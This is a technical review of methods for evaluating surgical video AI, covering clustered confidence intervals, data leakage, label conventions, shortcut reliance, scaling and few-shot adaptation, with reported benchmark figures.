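The researchers calculated the 95% confidence intervals with a bootstrap. They drew 20,016 frames at random from the 20,016 test frames, allowing repeats, and calculated the score. They did this 1,000 times and took the range that held the middle 95% of the scores. This method treats every frame as separate evidence, but the frames come from only 13 operations, about 1,540 each, and a model that misses an instrument in one frame will probably miss it in the next.

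A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent frames that would carry the same information:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of frames, m is the number per operation and ρ is the correlation within an operation. If ρ is 0, frames from one operation are no more alike than frames from different ones. If it is 1, the model gets either all or none of an operation's frames right. Suppose ρ is 0.1. The denominator is then about 155, and the 20,016 frames are worth about 129 independent ones. The margin of error for a score p is

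1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n_eff)

For YOLO's score, this gives 8.6 points either side instead of 0.7. The answer depends heavily on ρ, which Skobelev and colleagues did not estimate:

| Assumed correlation within an operation | Effective number of frames | Margin of error, points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,016 | 0.7 |
| 0.01 | 1,221 | 2.8 |
| 0.1 | 129 | 8.6 |
| 0.3 | 43 | 14.8 |

The test needs more patients, because labelling more frames from the same operations would hardly help. With a correlation of 0.1 between frames from the same operation, 13 operations can never be worth more than 130 independent frames, however many frames each one supplies.

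Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the size of this effect on real results in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*. They compared the ordinary bootstrap with one that draws videos at random and then frames within them. The second method made the intervals a little over twice as wide for outlining instruments (2,231 frames from ten videos). For action triplets (3,946 frames from 45 videos), it made them 13.3 times as wide for mean average precision and 7.2 times as wide for a measure of accuracy. The example with a correlation of 0.1 widens YOLO's interval about 12 times, towards the upper end of this range.

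The bypass study supports the same conclusion. The Strasbourg-trained model's accuracy on the 20 Bern videos was 72.4%, with what is apparently a standard deviation of 17.6 points between videos. That implies a margin of error of about 8 points.

Wide margins of error on two scores don't necessarily make the difference between them uncertain. YOLO and Gemma labelled the same frames, and an operation with a lot of blood or a poor camera view probably lowers both scores. A paired comparison therefore subtracts one model's score from the other's within each operation, then checks how much the 13 differences vary. Suppose they average 3.7 points, the size of YOLO's lead. If their standard deviation is 5 points, the margin on that average is about 3 and the lead is probably real, but if it is 10 points, the margin is about 6 and the lead could be chance. The same caution applies to Gemma's lead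 of less than two points on gallbladder surgery, which rests on 10 videos. Gemma's 41-point gain from fine-tuning is far larger than any of these margins.

Zhang and colleagues followed better practice in SurgKnowBench. They resampled whole videos, compared models in pairs and corrected for the number of comparisons. Much of the apparent ranking was then no longer statistically supported. Qwen3-VL-32B had the best average rank of the 17 models, but among the tasks it led, its lead over the runner-up was statistically significant only for instrument naming.

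### What an average hides

A single score can also hide the conditions in which a model fails. Reinke and colleagues reanalysed seven algorithms from a competition on outlining instruments. In frames where instruments crossed, the median Dice score (the overlap between predicted and true outlines) fell by 0.34, and by 0.52 for the worst-affected algorithm. Smoke and motion caused smaller drops. Crossing instruments appeared in 260 of the 2,231 frames, so these failures barely affected the overall score.

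Frame-by-frame accuracy also does not measure stability. Reinke and colleagues give the example of a model whose phase label flickers between right and wrong from one frame to the next. It can have higher accuracy than a model that gives steady labels but changes phase a little late, although a surgical team would surely find the steady one more useful. Of 46 surgical papers from a leading medical imaging conference in 2023, only one measured consistency over time.

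### One dataset, accuracies from 23% to 92%

Published accuracies for recognising surgical phases in Cholec80, the most widely used gallbladder surgery dataset, differ greatly. *Surg-R1* in the table is a surgical model that writes out its reasoning.

| Model | Training for surgery | Accuracy on Cholec80 phases | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SurgVISTA | Unlabelled video, then phase labels | 91.5% | Yang and colleagues |
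| Surg-R1 | Surgical reasoning | 80.9% | *Surg-R1* (2026) |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | None | 52.4% | *Surg-R1* |
| PeskaVLP | Narrated lectures | 45.1% | Yuan and colleagues |
| SurgRec, predicting features | Unlabelled video, then phase labels | 31.1% | Lu and colleagues |
| SurgRec, rebuilding pixels | Unlabelled video, then phase labels | 29.3% | Lu and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 23.1% or 25.6%, depending on the prompt | Lu and colleagues |

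PeskaVLP scored 14 points higher than SurgRec, even though only SurgRec learned from labelled phases. The two tests probably measured different things, so the gap doesn't show that PeskaVLP is the better model.

The reason may be that Lu and colleagues tested one clip per phase per video. Every Cholec80 score they give is a whole number divided by 273, such as 80/273 for the 29.3%, so their test probably had 273 clips. The usual test half of Cholec80 has 40 videos with up to seven phases each, or at most about 280 stretches of video. In a test with one clip per phase, a minute and a half of packaging counts as much as sixteen minutes of dissecting Calot's triangle. Always naming the same phase would score about 15%, compared with roughly 39% in a test that counts every frame. General VideoMAE scored 14.65% after fine-tuning, which is 40/273, so it may have given the same answer for every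 clip.

The ranking reverses on gastric bypass, where the pixel-rebuilding SurgRec scored 56.9% and Surg-R1 scored 49.9%. These numbers don't show which model recognises phases better.

Other scores in the SurgRec paper look suspicious for a similar reason. All seven encoders scored 15.69% on the Cataract-21 dataset, and six scored 53.33% on a set of colonoscopy videos. Models that distinguished the classes would be unlikely to agree so exactly. These encoders probably gave the same answer every time, as some general models did on the critical view of safety. The tests are also very small. The colonoscopy scores are consistent with a test of 15 clips, so the pixel-rebuilding SurgRec's 20-point lead there would amount to three clips.

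The paper's estimates of SurgRec's overall benefit also differ. Lu and colleagues put the average gain of the pixel-rebuilding version over VideoMAE at 3.2 points in their text and 5.4 in their comparison of four kinds of surgery. The scores for the 16 individual datasets give an average gain of 17.0 points. All three figures favour SurgRec, but they would lead to quite different decisions about whether surgical pretraining is worth its cost.

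Lu and colleagues also tested three general models with two prompts, the second stricter about the form of the answer. With the stricter prompt, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 8.7 points higher on a dataset of suturing practice and 6.3 points lower on one of short surgical actions. Lu and colleagues see this as evidence that general models are unstable. Some of it is probably noise, since those changes appear to correspond to four clips out of 46 and one out of 16. Most of the other changes were under three points, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B never did worse with the stricter prompt.

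Still, small changes can affect a close comparison. On hysterectomy phases, the stricter prompt raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 19.4% to 22.6%, matching the fine-tuned SurgRec. A fair test would use separate videos to choose the best of several prompts, the same way developers choose a specialist model's settings.

### Test videos in the training data

Leakage means that information about the test data reaches the model during training. The most obvious cause is splitting a dataset by frame instead of by patient. *Artificial intelligence for surgical scene understanding* (Carstens, Vasisht and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 188 studies of keyhole and robotic abdominal surgery, most of them about finding instruments or organs. Nearly a third of the 188 had split their data by frame.

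| Practice | Share of the 188 studies |
|---|---|
| Data from a single institution | 70.7% |
| Gallbladder removal among the operations | 59.0% |
| Split by patient | 58.5% |
| Split by frame | 29.8% |
| Test on data from another centre or source | 10.1% |
| Any measure of variability in the scores | 38.3% |
| Confidence intervals | 2.1% |

The review mostly covers specialist models, because 82% of the studies used ordinary supervised training and only four used self-supervised learning, the approach behind surgical video encoders. Its findings still matter for pretrained models, which are often compared with specialist models. If a specialist model's developers split the data by frame, it will seem better than it is, and the general model will look worse by comparison.

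Testing doesn't seem to be more careful in newer papers. In 37% of the conference papers from 2023, Reinke and colleagues could not tell whether the test set had stayed untouched. In a simpler check of 89 papers from 2025, the share was 74%.

Test data can also leak in a subtler way, through pretraining. Lu and colleagues split each of their test datasets by video before fine-tuning, which is good practice. But about 40% of SurgRec's pretraining clips came from 2,790 videos in 32 public datasets, including 15 of the 16 test datasets, and the paper doesn't describe removing the test videos. Because pretraining used no labels, the model can't memorise the answers, but it can learn what the patients, cameras and lighting in the test videos look like.

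LapGyn4, a dataset of gynaecological keyhole surgery, is the only test dataset that doesn't appear in the pretraining list. The pixel-rebuilding version of SurgRec beat VideoMAE by 5.5 points on LapGyn4, compared with an average of 17.8 points on the other 15 datasets. We would expect a smaller lead on LapGyn4 if familiarity with the test datasets helped, though one dataset isn't enough to confirm this. The remaining lead suggests that leakage isn't the whole explanation.

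Outsiders usually can't check whether a general multimodal model was trained on the test videos, because most developers don't publish their training data. That data may include public surgical videos such as those in CholecT50, and the owners of private videos often can't send them to an outside company. Rau and colleagues were able to use two private collections. One included ratings of how diseased the gallbladder was, made under the researchers' own scheme, so it's unlikely that any model trained on those labels. SurgVLP did well at predicting these ratings, which is some evidence that its surgical knowledge carries over to new material.

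### Has anyone tested these models in an operating room?

The evidence for general multimodal models, lecture-trained models and surgical video encoders comes from recordings. No published study appears to have tested any of them during live operations.

Testing of specialist systems has gone a little further. Carstens and colleagues found that 11 of the 188 studies had tested a system during real operations, five of them during gallbladder removals. These studies included between one and 40 patients each, and all 11 assessed whether the technology worked, not whether patients did better. *Surgical computer vision for intraoperative decision-support* (2026), a review of real-time systems for general surgery, also describes reporting of clinical readiness as inconsistent.

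Randomised studies are starting to appear. In *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, surgeons watched recordings of real injuries with or without EUREKA, a commercial program that highlights anatomy. For one of the videos, the share of surgeons who recognised the injury was 6.7 percentage points higher with EUREKA, but the confidence interval ran from 7.4 points lower to 20.8 points higher. Among surgeons with a certificate in endoscopic skill, 70.4% noticed the injury with the program and 84.6% without it. That difference wasn't statistically significant either, but overlays might distract experienced surgeons, and accuracy scores don't measure that risk.

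Researchers can test surgical AI in trials during live surgery. *Artificial intelligence for perioperative precision in surgical oncology* (Pan, 2026) describes a trial that randomised 136 patients to surgery guided by either AI-driven three-dimensional overlays or the surgeon's own reading of MRI scans. The overlays reduced the number of patients with cancer at the cut edge beside the nerves the surgeon had spared. Only 82 patients reached the 12-month follow-up, so the longer-term benefit is unclear.

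In a 2026 reply to a comment on their review, Carstens, Vasisht and colleagues list nine commercial platforms that are on sale or in development. They found no published data on how well the AI performs for four of these platforms, including one that offers live guidance during gallbladder removal.

Experience with bowel examinations suggests that better detection scores don't guarantee better care. Programs that spot polyps improved these scores, but Reinke and colleagues cite a randomised trial in community practice that found no improvement in detecting clinically important growths. The examinations also took longer and produced more irrelevant findings.

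For the critical view of safety, the outcome that matters is bile duct injury, which is rare. If a program halved the rate from 0.5% to 0.25%, a trial would need roughly 9,400 operations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change. So researchers will probably have to rely on intermediate outcomes, such as how often surgeons achieve the view, and these are only loosely linked to injuries.

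### What a trustworthy comparison reports

- The name and date of each model, the prompt or fine-tuning method, and how many labels from the test dataset each model received.
- The number of patients and hospitals in the test as well as the number of frames, with at least one hospital that supplied no training data.
- A split by patient, and a list of pretraining sources that makes clear whether they include the test videos.
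- The same frames, label definitions and measure for every model, with prompts and cut-offs chosen on separate videos.
- The majority baseline and, where possible, the score of a second surgeon.
- Confidence intervals from resampling patients, and a paired comparison for any claimed lead.
- Separate scores for rare phases and difficult conditions such as smoke or crossing instruments.

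## Why does general pretraining leave a gap?

General models probably trail specialists for several reasons, whose importance varies by task. In naming instruments, much of the gap seems to come from models failing to match a tool's name to what is on screen, even when they have learned what the tool is for. Phase recognition has two further problems: a single frame often lacks the information needed to identify the phase, and each dataset defines phases differently. No experiment has separated all the causes, but each would produce different results.

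### Knowing surgery from text but not by sight

Language models train on enormous amounts of text, including a lot of writing about surgery, but on far less footage of operations. If that explains the gap, a model should do well on written questions about an operation and badly on pictures of it.

Skobelev and colleagues saw this pattern in a small test of Gemma 3 27B. They asked it five open questions about pituitary tumour surgery, such as which landmarks identify the bony hollow that holds the gland, and the answers appeared to be almost entirely correct. One question was about when a surgeon should choose a Rhoton dissector (a fine tool for separating tissue) over suction or a curette (a scraping tool). On the neurosurgical frames, the model found the Rhoton dissector in 5 of the 5,713 frames that contained it and the curette in 35 of 5,539. It reported suction in about 97% of all frames,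 including 26,381 that had none. Five questions to one model are thin evidence of its surgical knowledge, but the contrast with its tool recognition is clear.

Özsoy, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026), in *Specialized foundation models for intelligent operating rooms*, describe a similar split for footage of the whole room, filmed by cameras on the ceiling and on surgeons' heads. They argue that general models can often explain what a sterility breach is, or list the steps of a gallbladder removal, but can't reliably spot such events on video. They tested only the visual part of this claim, using 23 tasks scored from 0 to 1, such as counting the people in the room, locating a tool and detecting a sterility breach.

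| Model | Score | Training on operating-room labels |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for each task | 0.191 | None |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.149 | None |
| GPT-4o | 0.180 | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.215 | None |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.249 | None |
| ORQA | 0.559 | One million questions and answers |

ORQA, the group's own model, is the small model Qwen2-VL-2B with further training, which raised its score from below the baseline to well above GPT-4.1. ORQA can process sound and three-dimensional scans of the room, but it scored 0.558 without them. The comparison favours ORQA in one respect, because its training questions came from the same four datasets as the test. Two of those datasets show simulated knee replacements.

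Skobelev and colleagues relate the problem to how surgeons learn. Neurosurgeons in the United States spend about two years in classrooms and anatomy labs and seven in residency, so much of their skill comes from practice that nobody writes down. That may be true of surgical judgement, but it can't explain why Gemma fails to name instruments, which the lay annotators learned to do quickly. Gemma seems to lack the link between an instrument's name and its appearance.

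*SurgCoT*, a benchmark built from 2,841 surgical videos, allows a rough comparison of the effects of missing knowledge and missing perception. It tested ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their average accuracy was 70.6% when they answered questions from the video alone, 76.0% with a written note of clinical background, and 83.8% with an extra clue about where and when to look.

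The clue helped more on average, as expected if the models' main weakness is visual perception. But the background note helped too, and Gemini gained more from it (11.8 points) than from the clue (5.4 points), so models may also lack some of the surgical knowledge they need. The clues may also reveal part of the answer, since they describe what happens in the video.

### Distinctions that are hard to put into words

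Some surgical judgements depend on details that are hard to describe, such as how taut tissue is or whether a thin film of fat still covers a duct. Models that rely on text to connect a picture with an answer should therefore do worse on these judgements than models that learn the same labels directly.

Some evidence supports this. The fine-tuned Gemma named instruments slightly better through a classification layer than when it answered in text, although the two runs also had different training settings. On the critical view of safety, an image network pretrained on surgical footage without any text did as well as the best model trained on lectures.

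Words can still help a model learn to interpret images. *LaSeD* (Tao, Scherl and Monji-Azad, 2026) uses phase names to train a vision-language model to recognise phases. A "teacher" copy of the model receives a frame and the name of the correct phase. A "student" copy receives only the frame and learns to produce the same internal features, with training changing only the part that processes images. The student can then label new frames without being given the phase name. *LaSeD* concludes that phase names are a useful training signal that requires few extra resources, which would be surprising if words were the main obstacle in phase recognition.

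People also seem able to name most of the cues they use to recognise phases. In *Surgeons vs. Computer Vision*, Mezzina, De Backer and colleagues (2025) asked 100 medical students, trainees and consultants in urology to identify the phases in video clips of robot-assisted operations that remove part of a kidney, and to write down what they had looked for. Participants mentioned surgical tools 92 times, anatomical structures 81 times and movements or gestures 48 times, all of which have ordinary names. Difficulty putting cues into words is therefore a better explanation of the gap for the safety criteria, where the answer can depend on a few strands of fat, than for phases.

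### What a single frame cannot show

A still image of a clamp on the kidney's artery doesn't show whether the surgeon is putting it on or taking it off, as one of Mezzina's participants pointed out. If not seeing the order of events explains part of the gap, both people and models should do better with a video clip than with a single frame.

Each participant labelled 17 frames from one operation, choosing from 15 phases, and then labelled the ten seconds of video leading up to each frame. The researchers also trained networks on labelled videos of the same kind of operation.

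| Who or what named the phase | Accuracy, single frame | Accuracy, 10-second clip |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 30.3% | 43.6% |
| Residents and fellows | 41.5% | 52.9% |
| Consultants | 41.2% | 53.2% |
| Network trained on labels | 54.9% | 58.8% |

Consultants mislabelled almost six in ten single frames, so general models' low scores on single frames are partly due to the test itself. All three groups of people scored 11 to 13 points higher on clips than on single frames, though some of this gain may come from practice, because everyone labelled the frames first. The network's higher scores don't show that it recognises phases better than consultants, because people labelled at least one moment from every phase, while the network labelled whole videos, in which long phases count for much more.

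The gain can be larger for a vision-language model. SUREON-VLM, the surgical model that Perez and colleagues trained on lecture questions and public labels, had a macro F1 of 55.3 on Cholec80 phases from single frames and 78.9 from clips. On HeiChole, the scores were 47.1 and 71.4. These gains of about 24 points are larger than most differences between models in this field. They may be somewhat inflated, because the model had learned phases from clips rather than single frames.

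Longer clips don't always help. *HTT-Net* (2026) describes a phase recogniser that did best with 256 frames and worse with 64, 128 or 512. Its developers attribute the drop at 512 to redundant frames. In Mezzina's study, a network with a minute of context beat one with ten seconds only when it trained on all the labelled videos (60.6% against 58.8%). With a quarter of them, it did worse (48.1% against 50.0%).

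A general model given a video clip may also not use the order of events. *What Happens When* (2025) reports that two sizes of the general model LLaVA-OneVision kept over 82% of their accuracy on nine video benchmarks when the frames were in random order, though many of those questions may not depend on order. On *Moment-Video* (2026), a benchmark about brief events, shuffling the frames lowered the scores of three newer models by 2.4 to 7.9 points, and removing the frames that showed the key event lowered them by 7.7 to 15.0. Both studies used general video, so the size of the effect in surgery is unknown. When Özsoy and colleagues gave ORQA a record of earlier events in the operation, it improved only modestly.

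A model's failure to capture the order of frames can't explain poor instrument naming, since a hook is usually recognisable in a single frame. Order matters most for identifying surgical phases and for telling apart actions such as clamping and unclamping, which look the same at any one moment.

### Labels follow local conventions

Cholec80 and HeiChole both divide gallbladder removal into seven phases, with similar average durations. Calot triangle dissection takes 15.9 minutes in Cholec80 and 17.2 in HeiChole, and gallbladder retraction takes 1.4 minutes in both. But the order of the phases varies. Wagner and colleagues found that about 15% of HeiChole's operations ended with cleaning and coagulation instead of gallbladder retraction.

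The phase names can mislead a model that has never trained on the labels. In these datasets, "gallbladder retraction" is the short phase, usually at the very end, in which the surgeon takes the gallbladder out of the body. But surgeons also use "retract" to mean holding tissue out of the way, as do the action triplets in CholecT50, and a grasper retracts the gallbladder in this sense for much of the operation. A general model given a list of phase names and a frame of a grasper lifting the gallbladder could reasonably answer "gallbladder retraction" and be marked wrong. A specialist model doesn't have this problem, because it learns what the label means from thousands of frames.

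The written definitions that Mezzina and colleagues gave their participants also overlap. In the phase "hilar unclamping", the surgeon removes the clamp from the kidney's artery. In "instrument removal", the surgeon takes clamps, vessel loops and other items out of the abdomen. One participant asked which of the two covers removing a vessel loop. Others complained that some clips showed moments between phases or fitted no phase on the list.

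In the *Heidelberg Colorectal Data Set for Surgical Data Science* (2020), a phase ends only when the next one starts, so idle time counts as part of the previous phase. A model that predicts no surgical activity while the instruments are still would describe the image correctly but get the phase wrong.

Experts also disagree when they label the same video. *Rethinking Generalization Performance of Surgical Phase Recognition with Expert-Generated Annotations* (2021) reports that four specialists each relabelled 24 of the Cholec80 videos. Their labels differed near the transitions between phases, and three specialists then agreed on revised labels. A model that matched the revised labels perfectly would still lose points when scored against the original ones.

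Differences in where phase boundaries are placed could explain a gap of a few points, but not one of 30 or 40. The average HeiChole operation lasts 40 minutes and has 7.6 phase changes. If a model and a labeller place each change 10 seconds apart, they disagree for 76 seconds, or about 3% of the video. A 10-second shift affects a larger share of a short phase, such as about 12% of the 84 seconds of gallbladder retraction, so it lowers macro F1 more than accuracy. Misreading a phase name could lower scores far more, because the same error would recur throughout a long phase.

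Özsoy and colleagues tested how well ORQA performs on unfamiliar labels by training it on three of their datasets and testing it on the fourth. It beat the model it was built from on every dataset, but its scores were only moderate until it was trained a little on the new dataset. They attribute the moderate scores to annotation conventions it had not seen before. Each dataset also has its own rooms and cameras, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the labels from that of the images.

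### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model may name the hook correctly because it recognises the hook, or because the liver and gallbladder in the background usually appear with one. Test scores on videos similar to the training videos can't show which, but a model that relies on the background is more likely to fail in an unfamiliar scene.

Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SurgXBench*, looked for this problem in three lecture-trained models (SurgVLP, HecVL and PeskaVLP) and three general ones (CLIP, BLIP and LLaVA), without any further training. They used five Cholec80 videos with boxes drawn around the instruments. For each answer, they computed a heatmap that estimates how much each part of the picture contributed, and kept only the hottest region. Their alignment score is

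alignment = (hottest area inside the box of the named instrument) / (total hottest area)

When PeskaVLP correctly reported a hook, an average of 6.6% of its hottest region lay inside the hook's box, although it named the hook well, with an F1 of 0.74. The general models CLIP and BLIP focused more on the instruments but were worse at naming most of them. When BLIP correctly reported a grasper, 32% of its hottest region lay on instruments, and the figure was 67% for the specimen bag.

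The results were similar for action triplets (instrument, verb and tissue), tested on 5,957 frames. CLIP's top guesses included the full triplet in only 1.4% of cases, and in another 59.1% they included the right instrument and verb but not the right tissue. PeskaVLP's top guesses included the full triplet in 20.8% of cases. However, the lecture-trained models' heatmaps overlapped less with the areas where instruments were moving tissue.

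Cheng and colleagues then blacked out the hottest region of each frame and tested SurgVLP again. Of the frames where its top five guesses had included a correct triplet, only 28.2% no longer did. In one example, SurgVLP still named the triplet after the black area hid the instrument completely. In another, it lost the answer when only irrelevant background was hidden. The researchers suspect lectures are part of the cause, because a lecturer's sentence describes a whole clip and doesn't say where in the picture the instrument is.

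These findings need some caution because a heatmap only estimates what a model relied on. If an answer does not change after the blackout, the heatmap may have marked the wrong place. The method for computing heatmaps also differed between the lecture-trained models and the general ones, which may explain part of the difference in focus. Some use of context is also reasonable, since surgeons expect a hook during dissection too. Still, the experiments show that a correct label is weak evidence that a model has found the instrument.

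General models can also use the wording of a question as a shortcut to the answer. Perez and colleagues tested each model on their lecture questions with and without the video. Random guessing would score 14.6%.

| Model | With video | Without video |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.2% | 31.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 46.8% | 25.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, thinking version | 34.1% | 27.8% |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 10.7% | 11.0% |

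About two thirds of Qwen's advantage over guessing came from the text alone, and adding the video did not improve MedGemma's score. On questions about the purpose of an action, even Gemini did slightly worse with the video. The benchmark already excluded the questions that were easiest to guess, so text alone probably accounts for more of the score on benchmarks without such a filter.

*SurgCoT* supports the same conclusion. Given the background note, GPT-5 answered 80.5% of the main questions correctly, but only 48% to 56% of the smaller questions meant to lead up to them.

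### Will larger models close the gap, or is labelled data the limit?

The best evidence for larger models is how quickly they have improved. In early 2026, Gemini 3 Flash named the instruments in CholecT50 about ten times as accurately as Gemma 3 27B had, without fine-tuning. On Perez's questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro did at least as well as SUREON-VLM, which had trained on similar ones. Scores also rose with model size within the Qwen3-VL family. On Skobelev's neurosurgical frames, the 2-billion-parameter model scored 0.2%, and the 4-, 8-, 32- and 235-billion-parameter models scored 9.7%, 11.7%, 14.6% and 16.3%.

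The gains in that series shrink fast, however. The last step multiplied the number of weights by seven and added less than two points. Skobelev and colleagues conclude that surgical AI lacks specialised data more than it lacks scale, though they acknowledge that future models might improve suddenly beyond some size. They cite their LoRA experiment, in which larger adapters hardly helped on new operations. But that experiment varied the size of the adapter and kept the general pretraining fixed, so it is weak evidence of what a bigger model with more pretraining could do. Several of the researchers belong to the SDSC, whose mission is to collect surgical data.

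ORQA is better evidence that labels matter. Trained on labelled data, the 1.7-billion-weight model scored more than twice as high as GPT-4.1, and a compressed version with 278 million weights still reached 0.525. In several cases, ORQA also matched or beat models trained on only one of its tasks, so a single model can learn many surgical tasks if the labels exist.

More labels of the same kind eventually stop helping, though. When Mezzina and colleagues trained their single-frame network on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of their 143 kidney operations, accuracy was 45.9%, 50.7%, 54.8% and 54.9%, so the last quarter of the data added only 0.1 percentage points.

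The choice of examples can matter more than their number. SUREON-VLM scored 39.5% when it trained on all 176,600 lecture questions, and 48.2% when it trained without the 100,000 or so that other models could guess. Training on those questions had apparently led the model to guess. Balanced sampling helped SurgRec in a similar way, and rare instruments were among the hardest for the fine-tuned Gemma. Labels from new kinds of operation would therefore probably help more than additional labels from familiar ones.

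The two views are hard to separate because a larger general model may also have learned from more surgical material, possibly including CholecT50. Scale will probably keep improving the recognition of common instruments, but it is less likely to teach a model where a particular hospital marks the end of a phase, because that rule is not in the images or in general text and someone has to supply it. Private footage with rare instruments would be a fairer test of scale, if its owners could run the largest models on it.

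## How far do a few labelled examples or outside tools close the gap?

A few labelled examples usually improve a pretrained model, but they close only part of the gap to a specialist. Using a single example is sometimes worse than using none. Letting a general model search a surgical library or mark regions of the image has helped less and has not made its judgements of the critical view of safety reliable. These methods suit hospitals that can label a few hundred frames or a few videos, but not the thousands of frames that fine-tuning usually needs.

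### Examples in the prompt

The simplest method is few-shot prompting, which Rau and colleagues tested with labelled frames from each dataset's training videos. For instruments, each example was an image followed by a list marking each of seven tools as present or absent. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro received one, three or five examples per class, drawn at random. Five per class could require up to 35 images before every question, but fewer were needed in practice because a frame showing both a grasper and a hook counted for both. To limit the cost, the researchers tested on about 1,000 images per dataset. They also reran the models without examples on the same images.

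With labelled examples, the F1 scores of GPT-4o and Gemini on the critical view of safety more than tripled. GPT-4o still scored higher on average, but Gemini improved more. Gemini's scores at least doubled on several tasks, including recognising phases in both gallbladder datasets, instruments in Cholec80 and actions in HeiChole.

Labelled examples probably help models recognise surgical phases because they show what each label means in a particular dataset. *Surg-R1* reports that general models often mistake dissection for retraction in gallbladder videos, and a labelled frame of a grasper holding the gallbladder during dissection could correct this. The gain may be smaller now, because both of Rau's models date from 2024 and newer ones start from higher scores.

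The threefold gain on the critical view started from very low scores. Without examples, SurgVLP scored about three times as high as GPT-4o on the safety tasks, so the gain would only bring GPT-4o roughly level with SurgVLP, a small model trained on lectures. The examples may also have changed how often the models answered "met". F1 is zero for a criterion that a model never marks as met, and the prompts contained at least one frame that met each criterion, a much higher share than in real videos. A model that answers "met" more often can raise its F1 while also wrongly marking more criteria as met, which endangers patients.

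Examples reduced the models' scores almost to zero on one task, drawing boxes around instruments. Rau and colleagues suggest that the models copied the coordinates from the examples without relating them to positions in the image.

### Teaching a lecture-trained model local phases

*Recognizing Surgical Phases Anywhere* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes SPA, a method that adapts PeskaVLP to a particular hospital. The hospital provides a written description of each phase, a few labelled frames per phase, and a graph showing which phases can follow which. PeskaVLP's weights stay frozen.

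The labelled frames train a small classifier. PeskaVLP turns a frame into a list of numbers f and the description of phase k into a list tₖ of the same length. The score for phase k is

scoreₖ = f · (wₖ + αₖtₖ)

where the dot multiplies the two lists item by item and adds the results. Training adjusts only the list wₖ, which represents what the phase looks like in this hospital, and the number αₖ, which sets how much the description counts. If the lists have 768 numbers, as in SurgVLP, seven phases need only 5,383 trainable weights.

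Like PeskaVLP, this classifier labels each frame separately, so its labels can jump between phases. The graph helps correct this by specifying which phases can follow each other and the minimum and maximum length of each phase. For gallbladder removal, it might allow packaging to follow gallbladder dissection but not preparation. A program generates thousands of artificial phase sequences by repeatedly moving to a random permitted phase, and a diffusion model learns to restore these sequences after random noise has corrupted them. When the hospital uses the system, the diffusion model restores the classifier's labels as if they were another corrupted sequence. This step needs no labelled video, but the program picks every permitted next phase with equal probability, so unusual orders are as common in the artificial sequences as normal ones.

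SPA also adjusts itself to each new video without labels. For every frame, it makes one prediction from the classifier, one from similarity to the labelled frames, and one from similarity to the written descriptions. It then trains two small added layers on that video to make the predictions agree, on the assumption that an answer reached in several ways is more likely to be right. But all three predictions depend on the same frozen image network, so they may share the same mistake, which the adjustment would then reinforce.

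The table gives F1 scores for phases, and image counts are per phase. The plain classifier learns only from the labelled frames, without descriptions, a graph or adjustment.

| Method | Images per phase | Gallbladder | Gastric bypass, Bern | Hysterectomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PeskaVLP | 0 | 34.2 | 22.6 | 28.6 |
| Plain classifier | 1 | 26.2 | 15.0 | 33.9 |
| Plain classifier | 32 | 38.4 | 29.7 | 44.7 |
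| SPA | 1 | 44.5 | 24.3 | 51.5 |
| SPA | 16 | 55.1 | 38.7 | 58.9 |
| SPA | 32 | 55.7 | 43.5 | 60.4 |
| ResNet-50 | All labels | 80.3 | 42.4 | – |

With one image per phase, the plain classifier did worse than PeskaVLP without labels on gallbladder removal and the Bern bypasses. Using 32 images added only about four points on gallbladder removal, so most of the advantage SPA had there came from SPA's other steps. Doubling the images from 16 to 32 barely changed SPA's score on gallbladder removal but added almost five points on the Bern bypasses.

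The step that helped most depended on the operation. With 16 images per phase, adjusting to each video raised F1 on gallbladder removals from 38.2 to 51.9, and the graph added another three points. On the Strasbourg gastric bypasses, the adjustment added six points and the graph about eleven, for a final score of about 52. The graph probably helped more there because a gastric bypass has more phases and its individual frames are harder to tell apart.

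A graph from another hospital can help or hurt. When Yuan and colleagues used Bern's graph on the Strasbourg videos, the F1 was 39.1, lower than with no graph. That graph probably rules out some sequences that are normal in Strasbourg, where surgeons include more phases. Strasbourg's graph, however, worked slightly better on the Bern videos than Bern's own (41.6 against 38.7). A hospital would therefore benefit from testing its graph on a few labelled videos before relying on it.

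Yuan and colleagues emphasise that SPA beat full supervision on the Bern videos with about 300 times less labelled data. The fully supervised model was a ResNet-50 that scored 42.4 and apparently lacked a network to follow the order of phases, which SPA has. The specialist model that Lavanchy and colleagues trained on Bern videos had such a network and reached 62.4. On gallbladder removal, SPA was about 25 points behind full supervision. Yuan and colleagues report a gain of 17.3 points on that operation, but this is over one of the weaker few-shot methods. SPA led the best of them by 13.6 points.

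SPA can run on an ordinary graphics card. Adjusting to a 30-minute video takes 22 seconds, and the diffusion model takes another quarter of a second. But as tested, the method adjusts to the whole video before labelling it, so it suits recorded operations better than live ones.

Encoders trained on surgical video also have an advantage when labels are scarce. In one few-shot phase-recognition test in *A generalizable foundation model for intraoperative understanding across surgical procedures*, a network pretrained on surgical frames had an F1 of 37.6, compared with 28.2 for a network of the same size pretrained on ImageNet.

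### A few annotated videos from a new hospital

Labels on whole videos show when each instrument appears and disappears, which labels on scattered frames can't. Xiang and Heiselman (2026) tested how many fully labelled videos their system, *SurgStreamer*, needs to work in a new place. SurgStreamer alerts the surgical team to events they ask about, such as "tell me when the clip applier appears during Calot triangle dissection". One part identifies the instruments, actions and phases each second. Another part, the controller, decides when to raise an alert, using only the first part's probabilities and timing and not the instruments' names.

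The score is an F1 for alerts. An alert counts as correct only if it comes within about two seconds of the event for an instrument, or ten seconds for a phase. This is a strict test even for people. For the same 45 gallbladder operations, agreement between two independent sets of labels on when an instrument appeared ranged from an F1 of 0.55 to 0.89, depending on the instrument.

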